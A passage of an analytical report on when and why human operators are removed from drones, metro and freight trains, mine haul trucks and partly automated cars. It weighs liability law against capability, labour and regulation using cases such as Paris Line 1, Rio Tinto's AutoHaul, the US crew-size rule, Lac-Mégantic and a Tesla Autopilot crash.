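The same distinction matters for drones, where the FAA has proposed removing the requirement for a licensed pilot. Under current US rules for small commercial drones, a person with a remote pilot certificate is responsible for each flight and must keep the aircraft in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. The FAA's proposed Part 108, published on 7 August 2025, would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's view. The company would hold a permit or certificate and answer to the FAA for the whole operation. It would appoint an operations supervisor and flight coordinators, who would not need a pilot certificate. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, sees uses for such flights in emergency response, inspection and deliveries.

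The FAA has not yet issued the final rule, which could differ from the proposal. Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026. On 3 December, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the text had been under White House review since 10 July.

Under the proposal, a flight coordinator would still watch the drones and could step in, so the human operator is not fully removed here either. But one person might watch many aircraft, which is a much larger step than anything EASA is considering for airliners. The difference in potential harm explains much of this gap, since a small drone has no passengers and may hurt nobody if it fails over a field. Capability and the size of the possible loss both favour removing operators from drones, independently of the law of damages.

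Moving regulatory responsibility to the company determines whom the FAA can fine or ground, but doesn't by itself determine who pays when a drone injures someone. A delivery company that employs its remote pilots already pays for injuries caused by their carelessness, and under the new system it would still pay for those caused by careless supervisors, coordinators and maintenance staff. The change would matter more to companies that hire independent pilots, because they could become liable for some accidents now blamed only on the contractor.

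Regulatory rules can still affect damages indirectly, since American courts often treat breach of a safety rule as evidence of negligence. For example, under the FAA's proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone in some airspace. If the two collided, the crewed aircraft's pilot would have broken the rule, and the drone company would probably pay less. Drone companies would get lower liability and permission to fly on the same day, so it would be hard to tell afterwards which had persuaded them to do without pilots. The FAA reopened public comment on the provision in January 2026, and government auditors later found gaps in the agency's planning for avoiding collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

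## Driverless metros and freight trains

Trains are easier to automate than aircraft or cars because they don't steer. An automatic system has to start the train, keep to a safe speed, stop at the right place and stay clear of the train ahead. Trains on London's Victoria line have done most of this automatically since 1968, but each still has an operator in the cab. Metro trains elsewhere run with no staff aboard, so railways, unlike airliners, provide examples of vehicles from which the last operator has been removed.

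The industry divides automation into four grades, GoA1 to GoA4.

| Grade | What the machine does | What staff on the train do |
|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Brakes if the driver passes a red signal or goes too fast | A driver starts, drives and stops the train and works the doors |
| GoA2 | Drives from one station to the next | An operator in the cab closes the doors, starts the train and takes over if something fails |
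| GoA3 | Runs the train with nobody in the cab | An attendant travels with the passengers, usually works the doors and helps in emergencies |
| GoA4 | Does everything in normal service | Nobody needs to be aboard |

Rail Engineer's *Paris Metro Line 1* gives the Docklands Light Railway in east London as an example of GoA3 and airport shuttles as typical of GoA4. Even on a GoA4 line, controllers watch from a control room and can speak to passengers. Controllers also oversaw metro lines when every train had a driver, so the change to compare across railways is the removal of the driver.

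GoA4 has spread quickly. At the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one GoA4 line, up from 13 in 2000, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) by UITP, the international public transport association. These lines covered 2,279 km, or 11% of the world's metro length. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) counted 1,026 km at the end of 2018 and forecast that this would triple by 2023 if projects went to plan. The length more than doubled but fell short of that forecast. Riyadh has since opened six driverless lines, with a total length of 176 km according to Gulf News' *List* (2025).

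These totals are weak evidence of why operators are removed, because many of the lines were new and never had drivers. A city building a new line can design the tunnels and platforms for driverless trains and has no existing drivers to bargain with. Old lines that already had drivers are better evidence.

### Converting Paris Line 1

Line 1 of the Paris Metro opened in 1900 and carried about 750,000 passengers a day by the time it was converted to driverless operation. Its operator, RATP, had opened Line 14 as a driverless line in 1998 and then asked whether it could convert an existing line. A 2003 study found that it could, and RATP's board approved the plan for Line 1 in April 2004.

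According to slides from ALAMYS (2012), the safety standard was "better than the train driver in all fields", which meant analysing every safety task that drivers performed. One of those tasks is watching for people on the track, and RATP dealt with it mainly by keeping people off the track with platform doors (954 by Rail UK's count). It also installed cameras and alarms in every car, linked to the control room. If a passenger sets off an alarm, a moving train continues to the next station, where staff can reach it and passengers can get off safely. For trains that stop between stations, RATP created mobile teams based every four or five stations.

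The platform doors were meant to reduce delays as well as improve safety. Intelligent Transport's *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation* reports that people on the tracks and blocked train doors caused 72% of the line's delays, and that such incidents had risen by 75% in ten years.

The doors were also the hardest part of the engineering. Contractors had to raise and strengthen the platforms, pouring concrete at night and closing stations while it set. According to ClearSy (2020), whole sections of the line closed repeatedly, on Sunday mornings for example, for up to several months, although RATP advertised a conversion without interruptions. The new signalling worked alongside the old so that trains with and without drivers could share the track. UITP (2010) expected the first driverless train to carry passengers in June 2011. Eight driverless trains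 entered service that November, running between trains with drivers, and RATP expected to replace the last of the old trains by January 2013.

The project cost €600 million, with €400 million spent on new trains, €150 million on control and communications, and €50 million on platform doors. RATP paid for all of it and said that automation added only 4% to what it would have had to invest anyway, according to ITS International's *Paris metro world first inaugurated today*. That would be about €23 million, but the doors alone cost twice as much, so the 4% figure makes sense only if RATP would have installed many of them anyway or if automation saved money elsewhere. Still, most of the budget went on trains and signalling, and removing drivers is much cheaper when such equipment already needs replacing, as much of the network's 30- to 40-year-old equipment did when RATP began planning.

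About 250 drivers worked on Line 1, and RATP began negotiating with their unions in 2007. The drivers' main options were to move to another line, retire once the conversion was complete, or retrain for more senior jobs in the control centre or stations. Rail Engineer describes the talks as constructive, though its account comes from RATP's project manager and press officer.

### Why the Victoria line kept its operators

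On the Victoria line, the operator closes the doors and presses a pair of buttons, and the train drives itself to the next station. London Underground replaced the line's trains and signalling between about 2009 and 2012, at almost the same time as the Paris conversion. Replacing old equipment gave both cities a chance to remove drivers. Paris did so, but London kept the cab and the operator.

Physical conditions help explain the difference. The Victoria line has no platform doors, and its narrow tunnels leave little room beside a train, so passengers escaping from a stopped train have to climb out at the end and walk along the track. An operator is useful then, even if the train drives itself. Rail Engineer wrote that London's shallower lines resembled the Paris Metro but that the deep tunnels "would need careful thought". Platform doors alone are not enough to make a line driverless. Some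 stations on London's Jubilee line have them, and its trains still have drivers. RATP's engineers visited the line to check that drivers could stop accurately enough to line up with the doors.

Labour is the other obvious difference. London's main rail unions, ASLEF and the RMT, oppose driverless trains, and a strike by train operators can close much of the network. The Docklands Light Railway, also in London, has run without drivers in cabs since it opened in 1987. It had no drivers to displace, and its engineers could plan for automation from the start, so it fits the labour and capability explanations equally well.

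### Operators that pay either way

If liability gives London Underground any incentive, it is to remove the operator. London Underground pays if a Victoria line operator carelessly injures a passenger, but on the UK taskforce's reasoning it might not pay for an injury caused by a software fault that nobody could have prevented. The saving would probably be small, because a court could easily find it careless to run driverless trains without platform doors or a good evacuation plan.

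In Paris, liability gives the metro operator, RATP, little incentive either to keep or to remove drivers. French courts have long treated a ticket as including a promise to deliver the passenger unharmed, so RATP generally has to pay after a crash whether or not anyone was careless. Removing the drivers from Line 1 would therefore have changed its share of losses very little.

Paris removed its drivers and London did not. If liability decided the timing, London would have removed its drivers first, or both cities would have done so at about the same time.

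Comparing lines within Paris removes the differences between legal systems. RATP has run Lines 1 and 14 without drivers for years while keeping drivers on other lines. Liability can't explain that difference, because the same company runs these lines under the same liability rules. The regional transport authority decided in 2022 to automate Line 13, and Siemens has won the contract to supply the control system. The condition of each line more easily explains the order in which they were chosen for automation. Line 14 was new, and Line 1 was severely overcrowded and due for modernisation.

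### Rio Tinto's ore trains

The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless freight trains on its own railway in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. The system, called AutoHaul, carries iron ore from 16 mines to the coast in trains about 2.4 km long. According to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*, staff in Perth, 1,500 km away, set the routes, and computers then drive the trains.

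Rio Tinto removed the drivers from its trains in stages. RailTech's *Rio Tinto gains accreditation for autonomous train operations* reports that trains began driving themselves in early 2017 while a driver aboard monitored them, and that the first run without a driver, over almost 100 km, took place that October. The national rail safety regulator approved driverless operation in May 2018, according to Engineering News' *Rio gets accreditation for AutoHaul*. TechCentral.ie reported that the regulator's officials had visited the railway several times over 18 months. When approval came, trains were driving themselves for about 65% of all train kilometres, but nearly always with a driver aboard. iTnews' *Rio Tinto's autonomous trains get regulatory approval* says the company planned to extend driverless running gradually across its 1,700 km of track. The state's mines minister celebrated the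 finished system in June 2019, according to the Government of Western Australia's *McGowan Government congratulates Rio Tinto on AutoHaul*, which puts the cost at $940 million.

Rio Tinto is close to example (a) in the first section, the deployer that bears every loss. It owns the mines, the track and the trains, so a derailment damages its own property and delays its own exports whether or not the train has a driver. The liability and capability explanations therefore predict the same date for removing drivers, so AutoHaul doesn't show which one is right.

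The railway is private, but its trains pass through 42 public level crossings and people work on the track. The regulator, ONRSR, describes two projects to replace parts of the driver's job. In one, devices on the track make an approaching train sound its horn and flash its lights before it reaches a work site. The other is a feasibility study of cameras that could recognise people and other obstructions ahead. The study suggests that Rio Tinto was running driverless trains before they had this kind of vision. Running them without it is less reckless than it sounds, because a loaded ore train needs so much distance to stop that a driver who sees someone ahead can often do little except sound the horn.

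The published safety figures are limited. The Western Australian government said in 2019 that the trains had safely travelled more than three million kilometres, but Rio Tinto had given the same figure a year earlier, when almost all of that distance had been covered with drivers aboard. Rail Skills Hub later put the driverless total at 4.5 million km. Even if there were no serious accidents over that distance, the true rate could be as high as one per 1.5 million km at the usual 95% confidence bound. To judge whether removing the drivers made the railway safer, one would need the accident rate from before they left.

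### The American two-person rule

Large freight railways in the United States want smaller crews, but the government is blocking them. The Eleventh Circuit's appeal ruling on the dispute, *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), describes how crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. The engineer drives the train, while the conductor manages it as a whole and deals with problems such as mechanical faults.

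The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a two-person minimum for train crews in 2016. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, saying that its accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe, and tried to stop states from setting minimums. An appeal court struck down that decision in 2021. The FRA then issued a new crew-size rule in April 2024, which took effect on 10 June.

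The rule requires two crew members by default but allows exceptions. The largest railways can use one person if they submit a risk assessment and the FRA agrees that the operation would be "as safe or safer" than with two. Europe's aviation regulator applies the same kind of test to single-pilot flying. Smaller railways can start one-person operations by notifying the FRA and adopting certain safety rules, if they don't carry hazardous materials. Those that had already used one-person crews for at least two years can continue, even with hazardous cargo.

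The FRA gave several reasons for the rule. Some trains had grown to nearly three miles long. The rate of accidents caused by human error rose by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022. Automatic systems that prevent collisions and speeding still had outages, and they did not perform eight of the conductor's safety functions. The FRA also relied on research into crews' mental workload and on accounts from railway workers. One former engineer described a conductor who ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and waved a small child off the track after the horn and bell had failed.

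None of this directly compares the accident rates of one-person and two-person crews. In 2016, accident investigators recommended that the FRA record how many people were in the controlling cab when an accident happened, and the railways argued that the agency should have collected such data first. The dissenting judge objected that the FRA had not linked the rise in human error to crew size or train length. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* adds that one-person crews have been operating safely. But the railways offered no evidence that a second person makes trains less safe or has no effect.

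On 11 August 2026 the court upheld the FRA's two-person crew rule by two votes to one. It had to decide only whether the agency's justification was reasonable, so the ruling doesn't establish that two-person crews are safer. The majority thought that a regulator trying to prevent rare but catastrophic accidents doesn't have to wait until enough have happened to prove its case.

Unions played a large part in the outcome. More than 98.5% of about 13,500 public comments supported the rule, which is better evidence of organised support than of the rule's effect on safety. Reuters reported that the rule followed a union campaign to maintain crew levels, amid scrutiny of rail safety after a train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023 and spilled toxic chemicals. That train had three people aboard. The engineers' union, BLET, praised the Trump administration for defending the rule in court,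 although the Biden administration had written it.

Liability can't be what keeps conductors on American trains. Railways pay for accidents caused by their employees' negligence and would keep paying with smaller crews, yet they went to court for the right to reduce crew sizes. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, they complained that the FRA had ignored the cost of paying second crew members they would otherwise have cut. The court discounted that cost, partly because the FRA might approve some one-person crews.

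### Lac-Mégantic

American regulators took up crew size after an unattended oil train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, on 6 July 2013, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. The train had conventional controls and a one-person crew, so the case is relevant to staff cuts and to who pays after an accident, but not directly relevant to automation.

The Quebec Court of Appeal's *Procureur général du Québec c. Compagnie de chemin de fer Canadien Pacifique* (2025) describes the derailment. Thomas Harding, an engineer for the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic railway (MMA), parked 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope overnight, on the company's instructions. He set seven hand brakes, which provided about a third of the force needed to hold the train. The air brakes supplied the rest, and because Harding left them on while testing the hand brakes, the test didn't reveal that the hand brakes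 couldn't hold the train alone. The air brakes depended on a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut down its engine, the air pressure slowly fell, and at about 1 a.m. the train began to move. It reached 65 mph before it derailed.

It is unclear whether a second crew member would have prevented the disaster. The trial judge did not consider the one-person crew a cause. Canada's Transportation Safety Board, quoted by Occupational Health & Safety (2014), could not determine whether working alone contributed to the badly secured brakes, but found that MMA had not addressed all the critical risks of one-person crews. Ljunggren (2014) reported in *Canada Railway Audit ‘Inadequate’ before Lac-Mégantic Disaster* that the opposition New Democrats blamed the government for letting MMA run trains with a single engineer.

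Prosecutors charged Harding, the traffic controller Richard Labrie and the operations manager Jean Demaître with criminal negligence causing 47 deaths. The defence argued that MMA had trained its staff badly and lacked a safety culture. A jury acquitted all three on 19 January 2018, according to Radio Canada International's *Jury acquits trio charged in Lac-Mégantic rail disaster* (2018). Six people pleaded guilty to a lesser offence under railway safety law. Five paid fines of C$50,000 each and one received a six-month conditional sentence, according to Newswire.ca's *Guilty pleas to violations under Railway Safety Act*. MMA's Canadian company received the maximum fine of C$1 million for polluting the local waters, according to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Finding of Guilt and Guilty Pleas in Lac-Mégantic Cases* (2018).

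Harding took much of the blame but paid almost none of the damages, because the plaintiffs dropped their civil claims against him in exchange for his cooperation. MMA was liable both as Harding's employer and for its own failings. But The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Lac-Mégantic Rail Disaster* says the company lacked the assets and insurance to compensate the victims, and it went bankrupt soon afterwards. About 25 other companies paid roughly C$450 million into a fund to end the claims against them. Insurance Journal's *Lac Megantic Train Crash Victims’ Fund to Begin Payments without CP Rail* (2015) names Irving Oil, Shell and General Electric among the contributors.

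Canadian Pacific, which had carried the oil to Montreal and handed it to MMA, refused to contribute. Quebec's courts cleared it in 2022 and 2025, finding that it had no duty to assess the risks of another company's railway. Rochon Genova, a law firm representing the victims, reports that the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal on 14 May 2026.

A railway that can't pay the full cost of a disaster has a weak financial reason to employ a second crew member. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster costs $450 million, the railway can pay at most $25 million of it, and a second crew member costs $500 a trip. Counting everyone's losses, the second person is worth employing if they prevent at least one such disaster in every 900,000 trips. The railway saves money only if they prevent at least one in every 50,000. If the actual rate is between those two, the railway cuts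 a job that it would have kept if it had to pay in full.

MMA's finances fit this description, but that doesn't prove they influenced its choice of crew size. The far richer Union Pacific and BNSF also fought the two-person rule. Showing that being judgment-proof mattered would require evidence that poorer railways cut their crews earlier than richer ones running similar trains.

### How well each explanation fits

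Control of the track seems to explain only partly why some trains still have operators and others don't. It fits Paris, which closed off its platforms, Rio Tinto, which owns its railway, and American freight trains, which share their surroundings with the public. But the Victoria line still has operators even though its passenger route runs entirely in tunnels with no level crossings, while Rio Tinto's trains cross public roads with nobody aboard.

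Victoria line trains still carry operators, and technical capability can explain this only if it includes getting passengers out of a narrow tunnel as well as driving. Capability then also includes platform doors and better escape routes, and whether a metro has those depends on what its owner is willing to spend.

Union opposition is a good explanation for why trains in London and the United States still have operators. It explains Paris less well, because drivers there also had unions, and RATP still took drivers off trains on terms the unions accepted. RATP could offer those drivers work on other lines, which gets harder as more lines become driverless. Union strength may therefore affect the terms and timing of removal more than whether it happens.

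Liability is the weakest explanation for why operators stayed. It is not clear that any of these railways would have paid a larger share of its losses after removing operators, and the American ones lobbied and sued for permission to use smaller crews. Liability most plausibly mattered at MMA, where it would have encouraged the company to cut its crew too soon.

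## Driverless haul trucks in mines

Many of the trucks that carry ore out of the pit for Rio Tinto's driverless trains are also driverless. The trucks are in one way better evidence than the trains, because many companies run them under the same law. Some of these companies run trucks without drivers and most run them with drivers, so one can ask which companies removed their drivers first.

### How the trucks work

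A haul truck carries rock from an excavator to a crusher or waste dump. A driverless haul truck finds its position by satellite and follows a digital map of the mine's roads. A central computer sends it a route over a wireless network and keeps other driverless trucks off the stretch of road ahead of it. Radar and other sensors detect obstacles. The truck stops if it loses contact with the network.

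The harder problem is protecting everyone else at the mine, because water carts, graders and repair crews use the same roads and a loaded truck can weigh several hundred tonnes. In *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum advised mines to separate driverless trucks from people and other vehicles where possible, control who enters the area, and use systems that shut down safely when something fails. Vehicles with drivers can carry a display of the driverless trucks' planned paths.

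Staff in a control room, at the mine or in Perth, direct the trucks and respond to alarms. Removing the truck driver is therefore comparable to removing a metro driver, since people still watch the system but no driver sits in the vehicle.

### From Chile and the Pilbara to China

The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu launched the first commercial driverless haulage system in 2008, according to CNMRA. Its early customers were the copper company Codelco in Chile and Rio Tinto in the Pilbara. Fortescue, another Pilbara iron ore company, introduced its first driverless truck in 2012, using Caterpillar's system. BHP was running a trial at its Jimblebar mine by 2014, and Bulk Handling Review reports that haulage there became fully driverless in November 2017.

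The research firm GlobalData counts the world's driverless haul trucks. The figures below come from its latest report, *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026), and from earlier counts published by Mining Technology and S&P Global (2023).

| Date | World | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 769 | 561 | – |
| May 2022 | 1,068 | 706 | 69 |
| May 2023 | nearly 1,600 | 975 | – |
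| July 2024 | 2,080 | 927 | 562 |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | 1,024 | 2,090 |
| July 2026 | 5,684 | – | 3,843 |

In 2025, Mining Technology reported a forecast of close to 5,000 driverless haul trucks by the end of 2030. The number passed that forecast within a year, mostly because of Chinese coal mines, one of which had 420.

These counts overstate removals somewhat. The 2026 total includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still have drivers, and Australia's apparent decline between 2023 and 2024 may only reflect a change in what GlobalData counted. Suppliers' figures are even less informative about removal, because they count shipments and installations rather than trucks working with nobody aboard. The Chinese company CiDi reports more than 1,900 trucks shipped (Gonzalez, 2026, *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*). Its competitor Eacon reports more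 than 1,500 installations on battery-electric trucks alone (Edstrom, 2026, *Battery Electric Use Of China Autonomous Truck Solution Soar*).

### Who pays for an accident

A mining company usually controls the site, owns the trucks, and employs or contracts almost everyone there, so liability law matters mainly when a truck injures a worker.

Under Western Australia's *Workers Compensation and Injury Management Act 2023*, the employer pays compensation for injuries at work even if no one was careless. According to WorkCover WA's *Common Law* (2024), an injured worker can sue the employer for more only if they have a permanent impairment of at least 15% and formally register the choice to sue. Damages are capped for impairments between 15% and 25%. Workers therefore bear part of the cost of many injuries themselves, whether or not the truck had a driver.

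Above the threshold, the worker has to show that the employer was at fault. The employer has to pay if a truck driver's carelessness causes the injury, but under the UK taskforce's reasoning, the worker couldn't claim on that basis if software caused it. However, Australian employers have a non-delegable duty to take care of their own workers, so a mine would save much less from this gap than the courier firm in the first section. Many people at a mine work for contractors, and they may also have a negligence claim against the mine's owner.

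Criminal liability is similar with or without a driver. Western Australia's *Work Health and Safety Act 2020* requires a business to protect its workers, contractors and visitors "so far as is reasonably practicable". Designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers of equipment have a similar duty, and senior officers must take reasonable steps to ensure their company complies. The Act also created the offence of industrial manslaughter. WorkSafe WA, the safety regulator, announced maximum penalties of 20 years in prison and a fine of A$5 million for an individual, and a fine of A$10 million for a company, in *Are you Work Health and Safety ready?* Insurance can't cover the fines, but the law firm HFW notes in *Workplace safety* that it can cover defence costs.

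According to Armstrong Legal's *Industrial Manslaughter (WA)*, only businesses and their officers can be charged with industrial manslaughter in Western Australia. Keeping a driver to take the blame would therefore give executives little protection from the most serious penalty.

The offence took effect on 31 March 2022, changing liability while the trucks stayed much the same. Australia's driverless fleet grew by 26% in the year to May 2022 and by 38% in the following year, so the threat of prison didn't visibly stop executives from removing drivers. This is weak evidence, because the counts cover the whole country and mines order trucks well in advance. The penalties also apply to deaths caused by trucks with drivers, so the change gave mines no particular reason to keep drivers.

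Contracts between mines and truck makers could change the mine's share of losses, but companies rarely publish them. The department's code of practice divides the safety work between them but doesn't specify who pays for losses. The maker tests the system and tells the mine about any remaining risks. The mine trains its workers, plans safe procedures and checks the equipment it supplies, such as Wi-Fi. If makers commonly indemnified mines for driverless accidents, liability would speed up the removal of human operators.

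### What a mine saves by removing drivers

Apart from such contracts, the mine's share hardly changes when the driver leaves, so the first section's model predicts that removal will follow capability and wages. Removal may also reduce the harm from an accident, which the model treated as fixed, because a haul truck's driver is one of the people most at risk. In January 2018, lightning struck a driverless truck and one of its tyres exploded, extensively damaging the empty cab. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 260* records no injuries.

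If the average accident costs half as much when the cab is empty, a mine that bears the same share of losses either way would spend less on accidents even if driverless trucks had almost twice as many. Liability here speeds up the removal of drivers, the opposite of the delay in the weak claim, because a company that must pay for injured drivers gains by taking them out of the trucks.

Wages help explain which mines would remove drivers first. A truck that runs day and night needs about four drivers, allowing for shifts and leave. If each costs A$150,000 a year (an invented figure), removing them saves A$600,000 per truck, or A$42 million a year for a fleet of 70 but only A$9 million for a fleet of 15. Both fleets need a control room and a wireless network, so large fleets should lose their drivers first. This matches Caterpillar's account that the early adopters had more than 70 trucks,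 and that it now considers driverless operation economic for some fleets of fewer than 15. Caterpillar sells the system, so its opinion about small fleets is partly a sales pitch, but it has less reason to misreport who bought first.

Wages explain the adoption of driverless trucks less well in China than in the Pilbara. Truck drivers in China earn much less, yet the country's driverless fleet grew almost sevenfold in two years. Liability could explain that growth only if who pays for accidents had changed about as abruptly. Cheaper Chinese trucks are a more plausible cause, since Chinese manufacturers now lead GlobalData's ranking of suppliers.

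Most public evidence on productivity comes from companies with a stake in the answer. GlobalData lists higher productivity, longer tyre life and lower fuel use among the benefits, but its report combines benefits that companies have achieved with ones they predict. Hancock Iron Ore and the equipment maker Epiroc say that 78 converted trucks at the Roy Hill mine have moved more than 500 million tonnes (The Construction Index, *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*, 2026). The trucks clearly work at scale, but only a comparison with the same fleet under human drivers would show whether they improve productivity.

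Safety is also hard to measure. Western Australia's regulator publishes accounts of individual incidents, but calculating accident rates would also require the hours each kind of truck worked. Human drivers have similar accidents. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 240* describes one from July 2015, in which a haul-truck driver working in good conditions failed to see a grader and hit it. Pascoe's thesis (2020), *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site*, was the first study of its kind and came twelve years after the first commercial system. Companies removed thousands of drivers without much public proof that driverless trucks were safer, though they may have had better data of their own.

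### Collisions at Jimblebar and Christmas Creek

In August 2014, during BHP's trial at Jimblebar, a control room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator. The loop existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground or told other drivers about it. The truck detected a water cart coming the other way but was travelling at about 40 km/h and couldn't avoid it.

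WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* records minor injuries to the water cart's driver but doesn't name the mine. According to PACE Today, BHP confirmed the location but said nobody was injured.

The regulator found that the mine's procedures for changing roads in the control system were inadequate. The water cart's driver had a display of the truck's path but was not fully aware of where the truck was going, which the regulator listed as a contributing cause. This resembles a moral crumple zone, although the driver at risk of blame was in a different vehicle. The regulator's account covers causes but not legal liability. BHP continued to automate the site.

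Two more collisions followed in early 2019, each between two driverless trucks. On 11 February, a slow-moving truck hit a parked one at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine. Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said the autonomous system had not failed (Burton, 2019, *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident*). The trade article *Not so autonomous* attributed the crash to a Wi-Fi outage. Both accounts could be true if Gaines didn't count the mine's wireless network as part of the system. That would clear the system's maker but not Fortescue, which is responsible under the code for checking the Wi-Fi it supplies.

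On 16 March, heavy rain at Jimblebar made an unloaded truck slide into the path of a loaded one. The trucks were moving at 14 and 27 km/h. In a statement published by ATN, Andrew Chaplyn, the state's director of mines safety, said BHP hadn't applied its speed restrictions because the storm came so suddenly. His department issued the site an improvement notice, which ordered it to put adequate controls in place. Mining Technology pointed out that the code's only advice for heavy rain was a general remark about suspending work in bad weather. Chaplyn said the department was still discussing the Christmas Creek investigation with Fortescue.

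Neither company appears to have brought drivers back in response. BHP restarted work at Jimblebar within hours. Fortescue was converting 100 trucks to driverless operation when its crash happened, and later arranged for Liebherr to supply 360 driverless electric trucks. The regulator held the mines responsible for their procedures and let them keep running trucks without drivers.

People are in most danger when they have to enter the trucks' area. In May 2021 a communications trailer failed and two driverless trucks stopped, as designed. Two workers went to recover them, and the trucks drove forward as the workers were trying to board. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2025) classes this as a near miss. At the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, a driverless truck collided with an excavator that had an operator in the cab. The state's chief inspector of coal mines told Australia's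 Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects. Inspectors advised mines to review how they restart trucks after communications outages.

### Why most haul trucks still have drivers

As the first section noted, the capability and liability explanations fit a driverless machine on a closed site equally well. Both also fit Chinese trucks, which a manager at the manufacturer Shaanxi Automobile told Xinhua drive themselves in mines and ports but assist a driver on highways (*From test grounds to worksites, China scales up real-world deployment*, 2026).

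Comparing mines with each other avoids this problem, because nearly all of them are closed to the public. David Kurtz of GlobalData, quoted by Mining Technology, estimated that "well over 10%" of Australia's haul trucks were autonomous or ready to be. If that estimate is roughly right, most of the trucks still have drivers, even though their owners have broadly the same liability as the companies that have removed drivers.

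Size and geology explain the difference better. According to the department's code, the decision to automate is commercial, and the benefits are clearest in bulk mining, where the work is continuous and large-scale. Mines with complicated ore bodies are harder to automate. The trucks suit the Pilbara's huge iron ore pits well, and smaller mines are now adopting them too. The contractor Thiess is converting trucks at gold mines near Kalgoorlie, according to AusIMM, and six smaller Komatsu trucks began driverless day shifts in Western Australia in July 2026, according to EACON's *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026). Komatsu is still developing models for quarries and construction sites and hopes to deploy them in 2027, according to The Construction Index's *Komatsu to develop driverless dump truck systems* (2026).

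Small mining companies are also more likely to be unable to pay court-ordered damages, which should encourage them to remove drivers sooner, but they have generally removed them later.

Regulation probably had some effect on timing. A mine in Western Australia had to submit a safety plan before introducing driverless trucks, and the department's code set the standard that they be "as safe as or safer" than ordinary ones. But Fortescue's first driverless trucks were running three years before the department published that code, so the lack of specific rules did not prevent their use. Labour opposition was also weaker than on the railways, since unions had lost much of their power in Pilbara iron ore mines in the 1980s and 1990s. Evans (2026), in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*, describes mines retraining workers for new roles.

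The clearest comparison is within a single mine, where driverless trucks are loaded by excavators that still have operators in the cab, even though the same company runs both machines on the same closed site under the same liability law. Australia's Mining Monthly gave a technical reason for this in its report on Goonyella: no manufacturer had managed to automate the loading.

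## Private cars that drive themselves part of the time

Most of the pilots, train drivers and truck drivers in the earlier sections worked for the company that had to pay for their mistakes, but the driver of a private car is the carmaker's customer. If the driver crashes through carelessness, the driver and the driver's insurer owe the damages, and the carmaker owes nothing unless the victim can show that the car was defective. So removing the driver can make a carmaker liable for crashes it wouldn't have had to pay for before, whereas an airline or a mine mostly had to pay already. Liability is therefore more likely to decide when human operators are removed from private cars than in any of the earlier cases.

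SAE International, a standards body, publishes a scale that grades driving automation from 0 to 5. This section concerns Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must always watch the road and correct the car's mistakes. At Level 3, the driver may look away while the system is on but must take over when alerted. Level 3 removes the operator only partly, because nobody watches the road for part of the trip but a driver must still sit in the seat.

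At Level 2, the law usually treats the person as the driver, however much of the work the car does. Someone who touches the pedals twice in an hour on the motorway is still legally driving for the whole hour.

The first section's model needs one change to fit private cars. A carmaker doesn't pay the driver wages, so *w* becomes the extra amount owners would pay for a car that lets them read or answer email on the way to work.

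### The crash at Key Largo

The best-documented case about who pays at Level 2 began on 25 April 2019, on an unlit rural road in Key Largo, Florida. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts, most of which both sides accepted. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached for it.

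The car detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee had real control of the car, so he was not a moral crumple zone in the full sense. He admitted that if he had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet. Both sides agreed that he could have avoided the crash, or made it less severe, by doing what a Level 2 driver is supposed to do.

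But Tesla had reason to know that he wasn't doing it. In three months of ownership, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing to use Autopilot. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. According to Tesla's manual, the steering feature was for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on a two-lane country road.

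The order also mentions a Tesla commercial which said that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". This matches the liability explanation exactly, but it misdescribed the car. Tesla had staged parts of the film, and one of its cars crashed during filming. There is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial. It still shows why companies' statements need to be read with caution, since a firm that says the law is the only reason for having a driver is also telling customers that the machine is ready to drive without one.

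### From $129 million to $243 million

The victims' side argued that the car had three design defects: Autopilot worked on roads it wasn't meant for, no camera checked whether the driver was watching, and the car did not brake automatically for obstacles outside its lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists these claims while attacking the verdict.

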